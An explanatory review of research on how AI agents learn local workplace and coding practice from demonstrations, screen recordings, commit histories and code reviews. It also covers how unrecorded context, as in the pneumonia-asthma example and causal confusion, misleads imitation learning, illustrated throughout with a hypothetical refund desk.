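Earlier projects had asked demonstrators for sessions without mistakes. Wang and colleagues accepted sessions with mistakes because a model trained only on perfect ones can't learn to recover, much like the surgical trainees whose videos showed only operations that went well. Claude identified the wrong steps so that the model would not learn to copy them, and in its reasoning for the later steps it explained how to correct the mistakes.

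The resulting agents were still fragile. Wang and colleagues ran one of their smaller models 16 times on each task, with deliberate randomness turned off and almost identical starting screens. It completed 20.1% of the tasks in a single run but 38.6% at least once in 16 runs. Even a different date on the computer could change the result. Some runs failed because the agent did not click "Save" or made one stray click at the end.

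### Learning from ordinary videos

Video tutorials are a much cheaper source, but they don't come with a list of clicks. Song and colleagues therefore trained a second model to infer the action that turned one screen into the following one. This is easier than deciding what to do next because the result is already visible. They trained it on over 600,000 examples that a program had produced by clicking around on web pages. In a test with equal numbers of six kinds of action, it got 91.7% completely right, including the position of the click or the text typed.

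Song and colleagues then applied this model to 53,125 YouTube tutorials for 69 applications. Fine-tuning on the results raised the OSWorld score of Qwen 2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, from 1.9% to 13.0%. A model that already specialised in computer use improved less, from 27.3% to 31.1%.

Song and colleagues also tried retrieval, giving models a few relevant tutorials for each task. This raised the scores of three general-purpose models by 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points. The tutorial images alone did not improve scores. Adding the inferred actions helped, and adding reasoning that another model had written helped more. They tested one model with randomly chosen tutorials, and it did no better than with none.

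The accuracy of the inferred actions mattered a great deal. When Song and colleagues inferred them with an older method that was 72.3% accurate, fine-tuning on the same videos lowered the specialised model's score from 27.3% to 23.8%. Even at 91.7% accuracy, fewer than one in five 20-action sequences would be fully correct if errors were independent, so a model can evidently learn from sequences with some mistakes.

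Neither AgentNet nor the tutorials contain a group's local practice. A tutorial can show an agent how to enter a refund in accounting software, but not that staff in one office ask Marta about refunds above $200. AgentNet's demonstrators performed tasks for the dataset, so colleagues had no reason to expect the tasks to be done in a particular way.

### What agents could do in late 2026

The best agents have since scored much higher. In August 2026, an agent from a company in Zhejiang, China, led the OSWorld ranking with 90.2%, according to a Hangzhou news site (赵, 2026, *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*). *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) also checks intermediate steps, using more than 2,800 subgoals in over 300 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The models' failures included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current subgoal.

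OpenAI now offers such models for routine office work. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives the example of using Terra to read invoices and enter the details into accounting software. Choosing the right information can be harder than entering it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which models must find the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

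Engineers also train computer-use agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks itself and a program rewards successful attempts. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Lite*, report that both this method and training on stored examples improve models with public parameters. Their collection has over 30,000 tasks with automatic checks. A program can check whether a file has the right name, but nobody has written one that checks whether a wedding guest's refund should go onto a gift card. To learn that kind of habit, an agent would still need instructions from somebody or records of what the desk's staff have done.

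### Turning a recorded hour into a tree of goals

Recordings of people's ordinary work, such as those Meta has collected from its own employees, are closer to what a refund agent would need, but they are messier. In an hour, Marta might begin one refund, answer a question about another, write to the warehouse and then return to the first. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that turns such an hour into a written description of each task. People can read and correct these descriptions more easily than a cloned model's parameters.

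The method starts with single clicks. A click's position, such as (1900, 30), doesn't show what the person did, so a model uses the screens before and after the click to describe the action and name the program. Another model groups these descriptions into small actions, then groups the actions into activities that each have one immediate aim, such as finding out whether the lamp arrived broken. It works backward when grouping clicks, because a later screen shows whether an action has achieved its result, and forward when grouping actions, because what came before shows when the person took up a new aim.

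The next stage sorts the activities into tasks. For each task, the program keeps a short summary and a list of recurring details, such as file names, people or order numbers. It assigns each new activity to the task that fits best or starts a new task. The recurring details help it recognize the same task when the person switches applications. At the refund desk, the order number could connect a ticket, a chat message to Marta and a payment form. When the recording ends, the program merges any tasks with the same purpose.

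Finally, the method describes each task in two ways. One description divides the goal into smaller goals. For example, in a recording of somebody building a website for a study, it divides improving the design into making changes and checking that they worked. The other description lists the steps in order and marks which ones repeat, either once for each item (set up an account for each reviewer) or until a condition is met (change the page and rebuild it until the check succeeds). The program then combines the two into a single tree that shows the purpose and order of the steps.

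Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 38 recorded sessions from an earlier study of human work. The sessions totaled 42.8 hours and covered 15 tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. Each session contained only one assigned task, so to test whether the method could separate tasks, the researchers cut sessions into two to four pieces and shuffled together pieces from up to 15 tasks, producing 126 mixed sessions. The method scored 0.974 on a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is no better than chance.

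That is a strong result, but the mixtures were in some ways easier than a day at the refund desk. Every piece contained at least ten activities, whereas Marta may leave a ticket for only ten seconds to send a thumbs-up. The 15 tasks also had different aims, while forty refunds for chipped mugs might differ only in the customer and the order number.

Jiang and colleagues used the original, unmixed sessions to test the descriptions. GPT-5.5 judged whether each step description in a tree was accurate, and it accepted 74.9% of those from the new method, compared with 30.3% for the best existing method. The researchers report these figures as the shares of steps that each method reconstructed. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the figures were 87.8% and 68.6%, a much smaller lead for the new method. Without the tree of goals, GPT-5.5 accepted only 63.2% of the new method's step descriptions.

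People corrected their own mistakes in 89% of the sessions, and in those stretches the share of the method's descriptions that were accurate fell to 66.7%. An agent could learn from these stretches how to recover from mistakes, so inaccurate descriptions of them may matter out of proportion to their number.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the trees were useful to an agent. They had an AI system write a "skill", a set of reusable instructions, from one successful demonstration of each kind of task. A small model, GPT-5 mini, then used the skills on similar tasks it hadn't seen. It solved 18.57% with skills from the new method and 14.29% with skills from ordinary summaries of the same demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues report this as a 30.0% improvement, which is a difference of 4.3 percentage points. All the published success rates would fit a test with 70 tasks, in which case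 the model solved three more with the new method's skills. The model solved 8.57% without any skill and only 10.00% with skills written by human experts. Experts' instructions seem unlikely to help so little in general, so the result may have more to do with this small model than with the skills.

### The missing "if"

Programmers can build any procedure by putting steps in order, repeating them and choosing between alternatives. Jiang and colleagues' trees contain order and repetition but no choices. The researchers left choices out because a recording shows the path a person took, but usually not the alternatives she rejected or the moment she decided.

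This is a serious gap for a refund desk, where most of the dozen habits are "if" rules. In the recording of the lamp refund, a colleague writes to Marta, waits for her answer and pays $240. The tree would include getting Marta's approval as a step, so an agent that followed it would also ask her to approve the refund of a $12 mug.

A second recording, in which someone refunds a $40 vase without asking, shows that approval isn't always necessary. But the two cases differ in the price, the product, the customer and perhaps the day of the week, and any of these could be the reason. Hundreds of recordings would narrow it down. If colleagues asked Marta about every refund of $205 or more and about none of $190 or less, the limit is probably between those amounts. Jiang and colleagues' method describes one session at a time, but another program could compare the trees it produces. A model trained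 by behavioral cloning can learn such a rule without stating it, because it predicts the action from a screen that shows the price.

Either approach needs recordings of cases where the rule applies and cases where it doesn't. If one refund in a hundred is for a wedding present, there is a 37% chance that 100 recorded refunds include none. Recordings also can't show what happens when a check fails if it has always succeeded. Marta may check that each photo shows the product the customer bought. If every photo has, no recording shows what she would do with one that didn't. Looking at the photo takes no extra click, so in the recordings she looks the same as a colleague who never checks.

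Repetition is a partial exception. When someone tries a step several times until it works, the recording shows the failures as well as the success, and Jiang and colleagues' method records the condition for stopping. An agent could learn from this to resend a refund until the system confirms it, which might pay the customer twice.

Somebody therefore has to ask Marta about the alternatives, and the tree could show where to ask. A colleague could go through it with her and ask, for each step, when she would skip it and what would make her stop. An agent could do the same, asking about each step even when the records look complete, which the AI builders in Shi and colleagues' tests never did.

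Changing one detail of a ticket can test an agent's stated reasons, and the same method would work on Marta. Changing the lamp's price from $240 to $180 would show that the price matters. But someone has to think of the right detail to change, and they are unlikely to change a wedding present to a birthday present unless they already suspect that the occasion matters.

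## Commit histories and code review: learning a project's conventions

An agent's code may pass automatic checks and still break the project's norms. Jinja is a Python library that fills in templates for web pages. Its contribution guide requires contributors to add an entry to the changelog, a file that lists what is new in each version. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, running on the model Qwen 3.5 Flash, that had to add an option to one of Jinja's functions. The agent changed the function, wrote tests and updated the documentation inside the code, but it did not touch the changelog. Its changes still passed all 171 functional checks, which test whether the code does what the task asked.

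The task description didn't mention the changelog either. But the agent was working in Jinja's repository, which stores the project's files and their past versions. The guide is one of those files, so the agent could have found the rule there.

Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, has a norm that is harder to find. Its main encoder can't handle certain broken characters, so the existing code catches the error, repairs the text and tries again. An agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash added a second way to call the encoder but left out the repair, and its patch still passed all 18 functional checks. A comment in the old code explains the repair, but a contributor has to infer that new code calling the encoder needs it too.

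### What files, commits and reviews record

Many projects now write rules for agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of these files, 74.4% of projects' instructions included rules on code conventions and 72.6% included rules on building and delivering the software. These rules can conflict between projects. Among files with rules on code review, 7.0% include an instruction to check style and 7.7% include one not to nitpick it, so an agent can't safely assume that one project's conventions apply to another.

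Written rules can also be easy to miss, because some are in hidden comments that a web page doesn't display. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), which tests whether agents comply with projects' policies, therefore has a model extract the rules from raw files with the comments intact.

Instruction files and reviewers tend to cover different things. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), the files mostly deal with testing, conventions and the structure of the code. But when reviewers refer to code outside the change in front of them, they usually name one particular item, such as an existing function. A contributor could follow the whole instruction file and still write a function that the project already has. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found high rates of revisions for style (23.4%) and refactoring (27.1%) in agents' pull requests, and took this as a sign that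 general models miss local conventions. (Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does.)

An agent can learn norms that no guide covers from the current code, the commits and the review threads. Suppose it joins the programmers who maintain the refund desk's form. The current code shows that every amount is in the settings file, but not whether anyone would object to putting one in the form. The commits might show that whenever someone raised the limit below which customers keep the item, they also updated the shop's help page. The current files don't record which changes were made together. Only a review thread contains the sentence "we don't put amounts in the form", which shows that a colleague expects others to follow the practice.

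### Solutions that reviewers turned down

Review threads can also preserve the options a team rejected. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. A bug produced duplicate results from databases, and a developer removed them with the command distinct(). The fix passed the tests and the project accepted it, but developers later undid it because it didn't handle duplicates correctly on the PostgreSQL database. The bug stayed open for nearly ten years. In a new review thread, developers compared distinct() with two alternatives, dict.fromkeys() and Exists(), and chose Exists().

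Yu and colleagues gave the same bug to an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro. The agent used distinct() and passed every test. An agent that searched the commits might have found that the project had tried distinct() and undone it, but it would have needed the thread to learn how the developers weighed the three options. Some suggestions never appear in the commits because reviewers reject them before anyone writes the code.

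Yu and colleagues used language models to extract such "design constraints" from reviews in six projects, and people checked which constraints applied to which bugs. The resulting test has 495 issues and 1,787 constraints. On the issues from Django and SymPy, a mathematics library, three agents passed the functional tests at least 70% of the time but satisfied every relevant constraint on only 33% to 43% of issues. Whether a patch passed its tests was almost unrelated to whether it satisfied the constraints.

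This comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because some constraints came from the review of the change that resolved the issue, so nobody could have learned them from earlier records. Yu and colleagues also gave the agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their patches. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of patches that violated at least one constraint fell from 37% to 31%, and most of the models they tried passed fewer functional tests after revising. Missing information was evidently only part of the problem, though current models may do better.

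Old discussions are often relevant to new work. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel*, sampled 600 review threads about memory management in Linux, whose developers review changes on public mailing lists. They used a language model to reconstruct each discussion as a set of decisions, with the problem, the options, the arguments for and against each, the outcome and the reason for it. About 60% of threads contained a choice between plausible designs, and 34% returned to a problem that an earlier thread had dealt with. In one case, developers had to choose between a faster way of clearing memory and one that pauses so that other programs can run. The better choice depends on the system's configuration, but the merged code would contain only the chosen method. The percentages are based on the judgements of three language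 models, which agreed fairly well.

### Rules that the reviewers never wrote

An agent can reuse old review comments more easily if someone turns them into general rules. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) follows a system that does this at GA technologies, a Japanese property technology company. The system takes a past change, hides the reviewer's comment and has a model review the change up to three times. If the model never raises the reviewer's point, another model drafts a rule. This filter is sensible because it discards points the model already raises without a rule.

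During 65 days of use, 464 of the rules had a chance to come up. The reviewing agent cited 259 of them, and for 94 of those the records show at least one comment followed by a code change. The 205 rules it never cited may have been useless, or the right situation may never have arisen, and the logs aren't enough to tell which.

Asada and colleagues then compared 12 rules with the threads behind them. Later comments relied on 56 clauses of these rules. Only two of the clauses were explicit in a thread, 38 added something to what a reviewer had written, and 16 had no source that the researchers could find. In one example of an addition, a reviewer had suggested setting a minimum and maximum length for a list, and the rule added the reason that work which grows with the length of a list can slow or overload the system. Two months later, the agent applied that reason to a notification inside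 a loop, which has nothing to do with limiting the length of a list.

No one at the company had written the added reason, so the rule is partly the model's own advice presented as the team's practice. The reason is good engineering, though, and the developer's code did change.

Rewriting review threads as rules may not be necessary. In a small experiment, Asada and colleagues had a model review 20 code changes they had constructed, ten of which contained a problem it should report. The model fully identified three of these problems without help, eight with the original thread and all ten with the rule. One thread was a single sentence asking a colleague to write out the word "opportunity", from which the model inferred that it should object to variables called "bk" and "phone_num". But the rule seemed to help with exceptions. In five cases where an exception applied, the model wrongly demanded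 a change four times with the thread and twice with the rule. All of these cases came from five rules, and the differences between thread and rule could be due to chance.

### Attempting old tasks before seeing the answer

An agent can learn from commits even when no discussion of them survives. In *Learning to Commit*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent redo past changes and study how its version differed from the accepted one. This is close to coaching, except that the agent sees the accepted change without a teacher's explanation.

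The agent starts with an empty list of "skills", which are notes about how the project does things. For each old commit, the method has three steps:

1. The agent receives the code as it was before the commit and a description of the task. A language model has written the description to give the purpose without revealing the solution. The agent attempts the task, using the skills collected so far.
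2. The agent sees the accepted change and compares it with its own, looking at which files each one edited, how each solved the problem, which existing functions each used and how each is written.
3. The agent updates the list. It can add a skill, revise one or mark one as no longer valid if the accepted change contradicts it.

Suppose the agent had to raise the refund form's limit and typed the new amount into the form itself. The accepted commit changed the settings file instead, so the agent might note that amounts belong there. It would be guessing the rule from one example, but that example would at least show it a mistake it had just made. An agent that only read the commit might not notice which part differed from what it would have done.

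Li and colleagues tested the method on a private repository for training AI models by reinforcement learning. From its 2,738 commits, they selected 24 for learning and 7 later ones for testing, so the agent couldn't have seen the test answers while learning. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 with and without the skills. Across four settings, the agent learned from either all 24 commits or only those of the same kind as the test task, and it either worked through them one after another or processed them separately and merged the notes.

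One measure was file overlap, the number of files edited in both the agent's patch and the accepted change, divided by the number edited in either. In the best setting, where the agent went through all 24 commits in order, the overlap was 80% with skills and 61% without. With skills, the agent also needed 57 steps on average instead of 72, and its patches were 69% longer than the accepted ones instead of 159% longer.

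The skills did not improve code style. Li and colleagues had two language models compare the patches, and broke down the results for a setting where the notes came from commits of the same kind. The patch written with skills won on style 27% of the time and lost 38% of the time, and the rest were ties. It did better on how closely its logic matched the accepted change, winning 50% of the time and losing 25%. An agent can already see a project's style in the files it is editing, so old commits may have added little.

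Seven tasks are very few, so a single one can change the result a lot. On one task, the agent with skills edited exactly the right file and the agent without them edited the wrong one. Going from 0% to 100% on one task in seven raises the average by 14 points. The agent without skills was the same in all four settings, but its overlap ranged from 61% to 72%, presumably because its patches varied between runs. It did worst in the setting with the largest gain. Averaged over the four settings, the overlap was 78% with skills and 68% without. Even if the skills had helped on six tasks and hurt on one, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in eight.

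The published results also don't show whether the patches worked. They measure how closely the patches resembled what an expert did, and a different patch could be just as good. The study gives a reason to try the method elsewhere, but it covers only one private repository, so it can't show whether the method would work on projects with messier histories, where reviewers let more mistakes through.

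### Using old commits to find the right file

The clearest gain in Li and colleagues' study was in finding where to make a change, and a simpler use of history can help with that too. In *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) let an agent search the 7,000 commits before each bug report for similar bugs and see which files their fixes had changed. For a Django bug involving missing import statements, for example, a search for "migration" and "import" finds many earlier fixes to the same part of the code. The agent also had summaries of the 200 files developers had edited most often.

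With this memory, the agent's first five guesses included every file that needed changing for 76.5% of 500 bugs, compared with 71.6% without it. The agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. On 46 bugs from the projects with short histories, the figure fell from 67.4% without the memory to 54.3% with it. Wang and colleagues think that irrelevant commits distracted the agent. Some commits also had no link to the report of the bug they fixed, a common gap in bug records.

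Using commit history to find the right file requires much less from the record than using it to learn norms. The agent needs only a hint about where to look, and it can open the file to check the hint. An old commit can point to the correct file even if nobody would write the code that way today.

### RepoNorm: checking a norm against the current code

He et al., who reported the Jinja patch, built RepoNorm, a system that relies less on history. It searches a repository for norms before any task arrives and writes them into files that agents can consult. Each norm has four parts: the rule, its scope (the files it covers), the condition under which it applies, and any exception. For example, RepoNorm would turn the sentence "For new tests, use pytest" (a tool for running tests) into the rule "use pytest", with the scope "everything in the tests folder", the condition "when adding new tests"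 and no exception. Without the condition, an agent might rewrite all the old tests as well.

To find unwritten norms, RepoNorm proposes a convention and looks for counterexamples. In Jinja, several functions that reduce a list to one value return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. RepoNorm first hypothesizes that all such functions do this. It then checks the others and finds that the function for adding numbers returns zero and the one for joining text returns an empty string. So it narrows the convention to functions that pick an item from the list, such as the first, the last or the largest. It also detects that two of these functions share the same underlying code, so it counts them as one piece of evidence.

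A pattern without counterexamples still isn't necessarily a norm. RepoNorm partly allows for this by labelling norms as required, recommended or merely observed.

The system consults old commits only to answer a specific question about a norm it has already proposed. For the empty lists, it could check whether the behaviour survived when developers moved some functions to another file. An old commit can support a norm, qualify it or prompt another look at the current code, but it isn't enough on its own for the system to accept or reject the norm.

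To test RepoNorm, He and colleagues prepared 121 programming tasks from six Python projects and a separate list of 160 norms that applied to them. They measured the average share of applicable norms that an agent followed. The largest gains were on norms about contributions, such as adding tests, documentation and changelog entries. DeepSeek V4 Flash followed 33.8% of these without RepoNorm's files and 49.2% with them. Two other models improved from 32.2% to 43.4% and from 25.3% to 33.3%. General documentation that another program had written about the same projects barely changed DeepSeek's score, so the benefit didn't come just from having more to read. Compliance with norms about how the software behaves hardly changed, since DeepSeek already followed about 96% of them. The checks on documentation detected only whether an agent had changed it, not whether the new text was correct.

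At most 8.3% of patches (ten out of 121) passed the functional tests and followed every applicable norm. A typical task had eight or nine norms. If an agent followed each one independently with a probability of 73%, DeepSeek's overall average, it would follow all of them on only about 7% of tasks.

DeepSeek's patches also worked more often with the system's files, on 83 tasks compared with 72 without them. A gap that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time if the files made no difference, and He and colleagues made twelve such comparisons. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the gains in working code was statistically significant. The general documentation had also raised the number to 81, so the gain may not have come from knowing the norms.

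### Should history teach, or only check?

Li and colleagues have an agent learn conventions from old commits, while He and colleagues use old commits only to help check conventions found elsewhere. An agent that learns from commits can pick up things that the current files don't show. For example, the refund form's programmers may always update the help page when they change the limit. RepoNorm would probably miss this unless someone had written it in a guide.

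An accepted commit can include changes that no convention required, such as a fix to a help page that was already out of date, and a learner may mistake these for conventions. *Learning to Commit* keeps a wrong skill on its list until a later commit contradicts it, and does not search the current code for counterexamples. Its skills may also describe a convention that the team has since dropped. RepoNorm's rule protects against both problems, but its caution reduces coverage. In a sample of the norms it accepted, 86% were entirely correct, but the accepted norms fully covered only 35 of the 160 on the researchers' list.

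The two studies can't show which approach is better because they used different projects, models and measures. He and colleagues also didn't test their system without its history searches, so no one knows how much the searches contributed.

Zhou and colleagues combine the approaches in a system for reviewing Linux patches. It searches past decisions for concerns that might apply to a new patch, checks each one against the current code and drops those the code doesn't support. On 79 design choices that human reviewers had raised, it scored 0.259 on a scale where 1 means finding all of them and raising nothing else. The same agent scored 0.173 without the system, and the best competing reviewer scored 0.213. All three scores are low. Adding the step that plans and checks concerns against the code produced the largest improvement.

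This is a reason to have an agent treat patterns in the history as possible conventions, and to require other evidence before it treats them as rules. Some real conventions, like the one about the help page, will have no other evidence, and the agent should then ask a programmer. RepoNorm has a page where developers can accept or reject the norms it was unsure about. When He and colleagues had a language model review these norms instead, the share of their 160 norms that the system fully covered rose from 22% to 52%, but the share of entirely correct entries fell to 75%. A programmer who works on the project might do better, since she may know whether anyone would complain about an outdated help page.

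## Pneumonia records: decisions that rest on unrecorded context

Unrecorded context is information that shaped a decision but does not appear in the record of it, even if everything in the record is accurate. At the refund desk, it might be a phone call from the shop's manager. The best-known example comes from American hospitals, whose records seemed to show that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia.

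### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, a group of doctors and computer scientists wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home, which would be cheaper and more comfortable for them. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods of predicting which patients would die. It used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. About 11% of these patients had died. Each record had 46 items, such as the patient's age, temperature and whether they had asthma.

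One of the methods produced readable if-then rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that this method learned from one of the project's datasets that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so these patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Caruana (2017) adds in the slides for a talk that people with asthma often seek care sooner. None of the 46 items recorded whether patients went straight to intensive care or how soon they sought care.

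A hospital that acted on the rule would have harmed patients. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 20% would die at home (both figures are made up). A model trained on the hospital's records predicts a 5% death rate, well below the average of 11%, so asthma patients seem safe to send home. But sending them home would remove the intensive care that kept their death rate at 5%, and the rate would rise to 20%.

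Testing the model on more hospital records would not have revealed the problem. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) tested sets of such rules on 4,352 patients whose records were not used in training. One set classed 1,521 of them as low-risk, and 15 of those (1%) died, which matched the rate the project's doctors were aiming for. But all 1,521 had received hospital care. Ambrosino and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues both stated the assumption that a patient with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. For asthma patients, this was probably false.

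Caruana (2022) notes that the same model would suit a health insurer, which needs to know how patients do under the usual care, but would need repair before anyone used it to choose a treatment.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a neural network had an 86% chance of giving a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway because, although it had also learned the asthma pattern, they could correct it by changing one number. They could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural network too, but they couldn't see what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues later reanalyzed the 14,199 records with a more accurate model that people could still read. The asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of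 chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. Caruana's team suspects that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, which nobody had noticed in the original project.

### The average over what nobody recorded

The hospital models predicted what would happen to patients, whereas an agent that learns from tickets predicts what staff would do. A model that had instead copied the doctors' decisions would have sent asthma patients to intensive care. But copying has a similar problem whenever the people being copied knew something that isn't in the records.

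Let x be what the record shows, u what the decider also knew, and a the action she took. Her behaviour is P(a | x, u), the probability of each action given everything she knew. The learner sees only

P(a | x) = Σ P(a | x, u) · P(u | x)

where the sum runs over all the values that u can take. This is an average of her behaviour over the things she might have known, weighted by how often each was true.

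Suppose the refund desk has had 1,000 requests that arrived after the thirty days were over and that look alike on the tickets. For 30% of them, the manager had phoned to approve the refund, and the staff paid them all. They paid 10% of the rest. The tickets don't mention the calls, so they only show that the desk paid 37%:

0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 10% = 37%

An agent that pays at random at this rate will pay about 111 of the 300 approved requests and 259 of the 700 others. The total of 370 matches the staff's, so the monthly figures would look right. An agent that always takes the most common action will pay nobody, including the 300 customers whose refunds the manager approved. A language model can behave either way, depending on how much randomness its operators allow.

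The agent that pays nobody matches the staff's decision on 63% of requests, and the one that pays at random matches it on about 53%. An agent that could see the phone approvals could reach 93% by paying the requests approved by phone and refusing the others.

More tickets of the same kind would not help, because the learner's estimate of the payment rate would only get closer to 37%, which is wrong for both groups. With 100 tickets, the estimate could easily be nine points off that figure, and with 10,000 it would usually be within one. Cooper and colleagues found that their neural network hardly improved beyond about 3,000 patients, and concluded that more patients with the same 46 items were unlikely to help.

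The learner also can't tell from the tickets alone that anything is missing. They would look the same if the staff had chosen at random which late requests to pay, and paid 37% of them. In both cases, the average loss that behavioral cloning tries to reduce can't fall below 0.66 per request. If the record included the phone calls, it could fall to 0.23.

Sometimes an item in the record is a proxy for the hidden information, as asthma was for intensive care. Suppose the manager phones to approve 90% of late requests from business customers. The tickets will then show that the desk paid 91% of them, and an agent will learn that business customers get late refunds. The agent will be right most of the time, but only while the manager keeps phoning.

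Hospital records also contain indirect evidence of doctors' unrecorded impressions. Caruana and colleagues' model predicted a lower risk for patients who had not had a particular blood test, probably because doctors seldom ordered it for people who looked healthy. If a hospital stopped ordering the test to save money, the model would predict a lower risk for patients who would otherwise have had it, even though they were no healthier.

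### When the record holds too much

A learner can also go wrong because the record contains a misleading item. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car that learns from recordings of a human driver. The camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts the driver's braking very well, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. When the model drives by itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car never starts braking. If engineers cover the dashboard in the recordings, the model has to learn from the road and drives well.

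De Haan and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the model treats an effect of braking as its cause. They also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic video game, where models given the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than models without it. But the models given the path had about twice as many collisions when they drove, although the numbers varied widely.

The reason field in the refund desk's tickets is like the brake light, because staff enter "goodwill" there only after they have decided to make an exception. A model trained on finished tickets can learn to pay late requests whenever the field contains "goodwill". On a live ticket the field is still empty, so the agent refuses the request. Engineers can avoid this by training on each ticket as it stood just before the decision, much as Wang and colleagues did with the screens in AgentNet.

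If nobody knows which items are misleading, the learner has to find out. With n items in the record, there are 2ⁿ sets of items that the expert might have relied on. De Haan and colleagues trained one model that could work from any of these sets, then searched for the best set by letting the model act and scoring the results. On two simple control tasks, this recovered most of the lost performance within tens of attempts. They also tried asking an expert about the situations where the model's actions differed most between sets. That helped on the control tasks but not on three Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect guide to scoring well.

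Robots still have this problem. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl, so it may learn to look for the bowl. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) reports better results from a system that learns which features of a scene matter. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), robots that learn from people's comparisons of different attempts can make the same kind of mistake, even with many comparisons. These results come from robots, games and simulated cars, so they don't show how often a language-model agent would be misled by a field like "goodwill".

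The manager's phone call isn't in the records, so choosing among the recorded items cannot help. A desk has to add unrecorded context to the agent's training material, whereas it should try removing information if it suspects causal confusion.

### When a copy can still succeed

A learner can sometimes match an expert despite hidden information. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) worked out when this is possible. They count the learner as successful if its results are as good as the expert's overall, even if it acts differently in particular cases.

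If the record contains everything that influenced the expert's choice, the learner can copy P(a | x). If something is missing, copying still works as long as, given the right recorded items, the missing information is linked to the result only through the expert's action. Suppose some colleagues begin their replies with "Hi" and others with "Hello", and customers don't care which. Even if the tickets don't show who wrote each reply, an agent that uses the two greetings in the same proportions will do just as well.

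The manager's approval is different because it affects both whether the staff pay and whether paying is right. Zhang and colleagues proved that when the recorded items can't break such a link, knowing what causes what isn't enough to guarantee a successful copy. In some of these cases, a successful copy is still possible given the actual probabilities, for example when the record includes an intermediate result through which the action has its whole effect.

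The main example uses drone films of a motorway, which show each car's speed and position but not the brake lights that the drivers could see. In a simplified version with made-up probabilities, the right action depends on the brake light of the car in front. The expert always acts correctly and scores 1. A learner that perfectly copies how often the expert takes each action in each recorded situation is right only half the time and scores 0.5.

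Using every recorded item can make the copy worse. In a simulated version of the motorway, Zhang and colleagues trained one model on the speed of the car in front and another on that speed plus the braking of a car to the left. The first model's results differed from the expert's by 0.0018, where 0 is a perfect match, and the second's by 0.2937. The left car's braking depended partly on the same unseen light and partly on the weather, and the weather also affected the results. Training on the braking therefore created a misleading link.

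To apply the theory, somebody has to draw a diagram of what influences what, including things nobody recorded. A person at the refund desk who doesn't know about the manager's calls will leave them out, and will wrongly conclude from the diagram that copying the tickets is safe.

### Writing the reason down

The obvious remedy is to record the missing information when somebody acts on it. Advocates of this approach for AI agents call the resulting log of approvals, exceptions and reasons a "decision trace". For late refunds, one tick box for "manager approved by phone" might be enough, even if staff did not always tick it. If they ticked it for 240 of the 300 approved requests, an agent that paid those and refused all others would agree with the staff on 87% of requests, up from 63%.

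Reasons are harder to record than phone calls. The desk already has a field for them, but everyone types "goodwill". Even a conscientious colleague may write a rationalization, a plausible reason she came up with after deciding. Perhaps she paid because the customer was pleasant, but she believes it was because the customer was loyal, and writes that. An agent that learns from her entry will favour loyal customers, although nobody at the desk does.

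This objection is a good reason to log facts before interpretations. The telephone system can confirm that the manager called at ten past two, and another colleague can look at the photo that Marta says she relied on. Staff should also log their reasons for refusing refunds. If 60% of the customers who got a late refund were "loyal", and so were 60% of those who didn't, loyalty doesn't explain the decisions. Changing only the customer's loyalty on an invented ticket would test this reason further.

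A rationalization can still be useful. If Marta and her colleagues read "we make exceptions for loyal customers" and agree that they want to work that way, they can adopt it as a rule, even if it wasn't their real reason in the past. They should then tell the agent the rule directly, because the old tickets don't follow it. Having to give reasons may also change what people do. A colleague may be slower to pay a pleasant customer if "pleasant" is the only reason she can write down.

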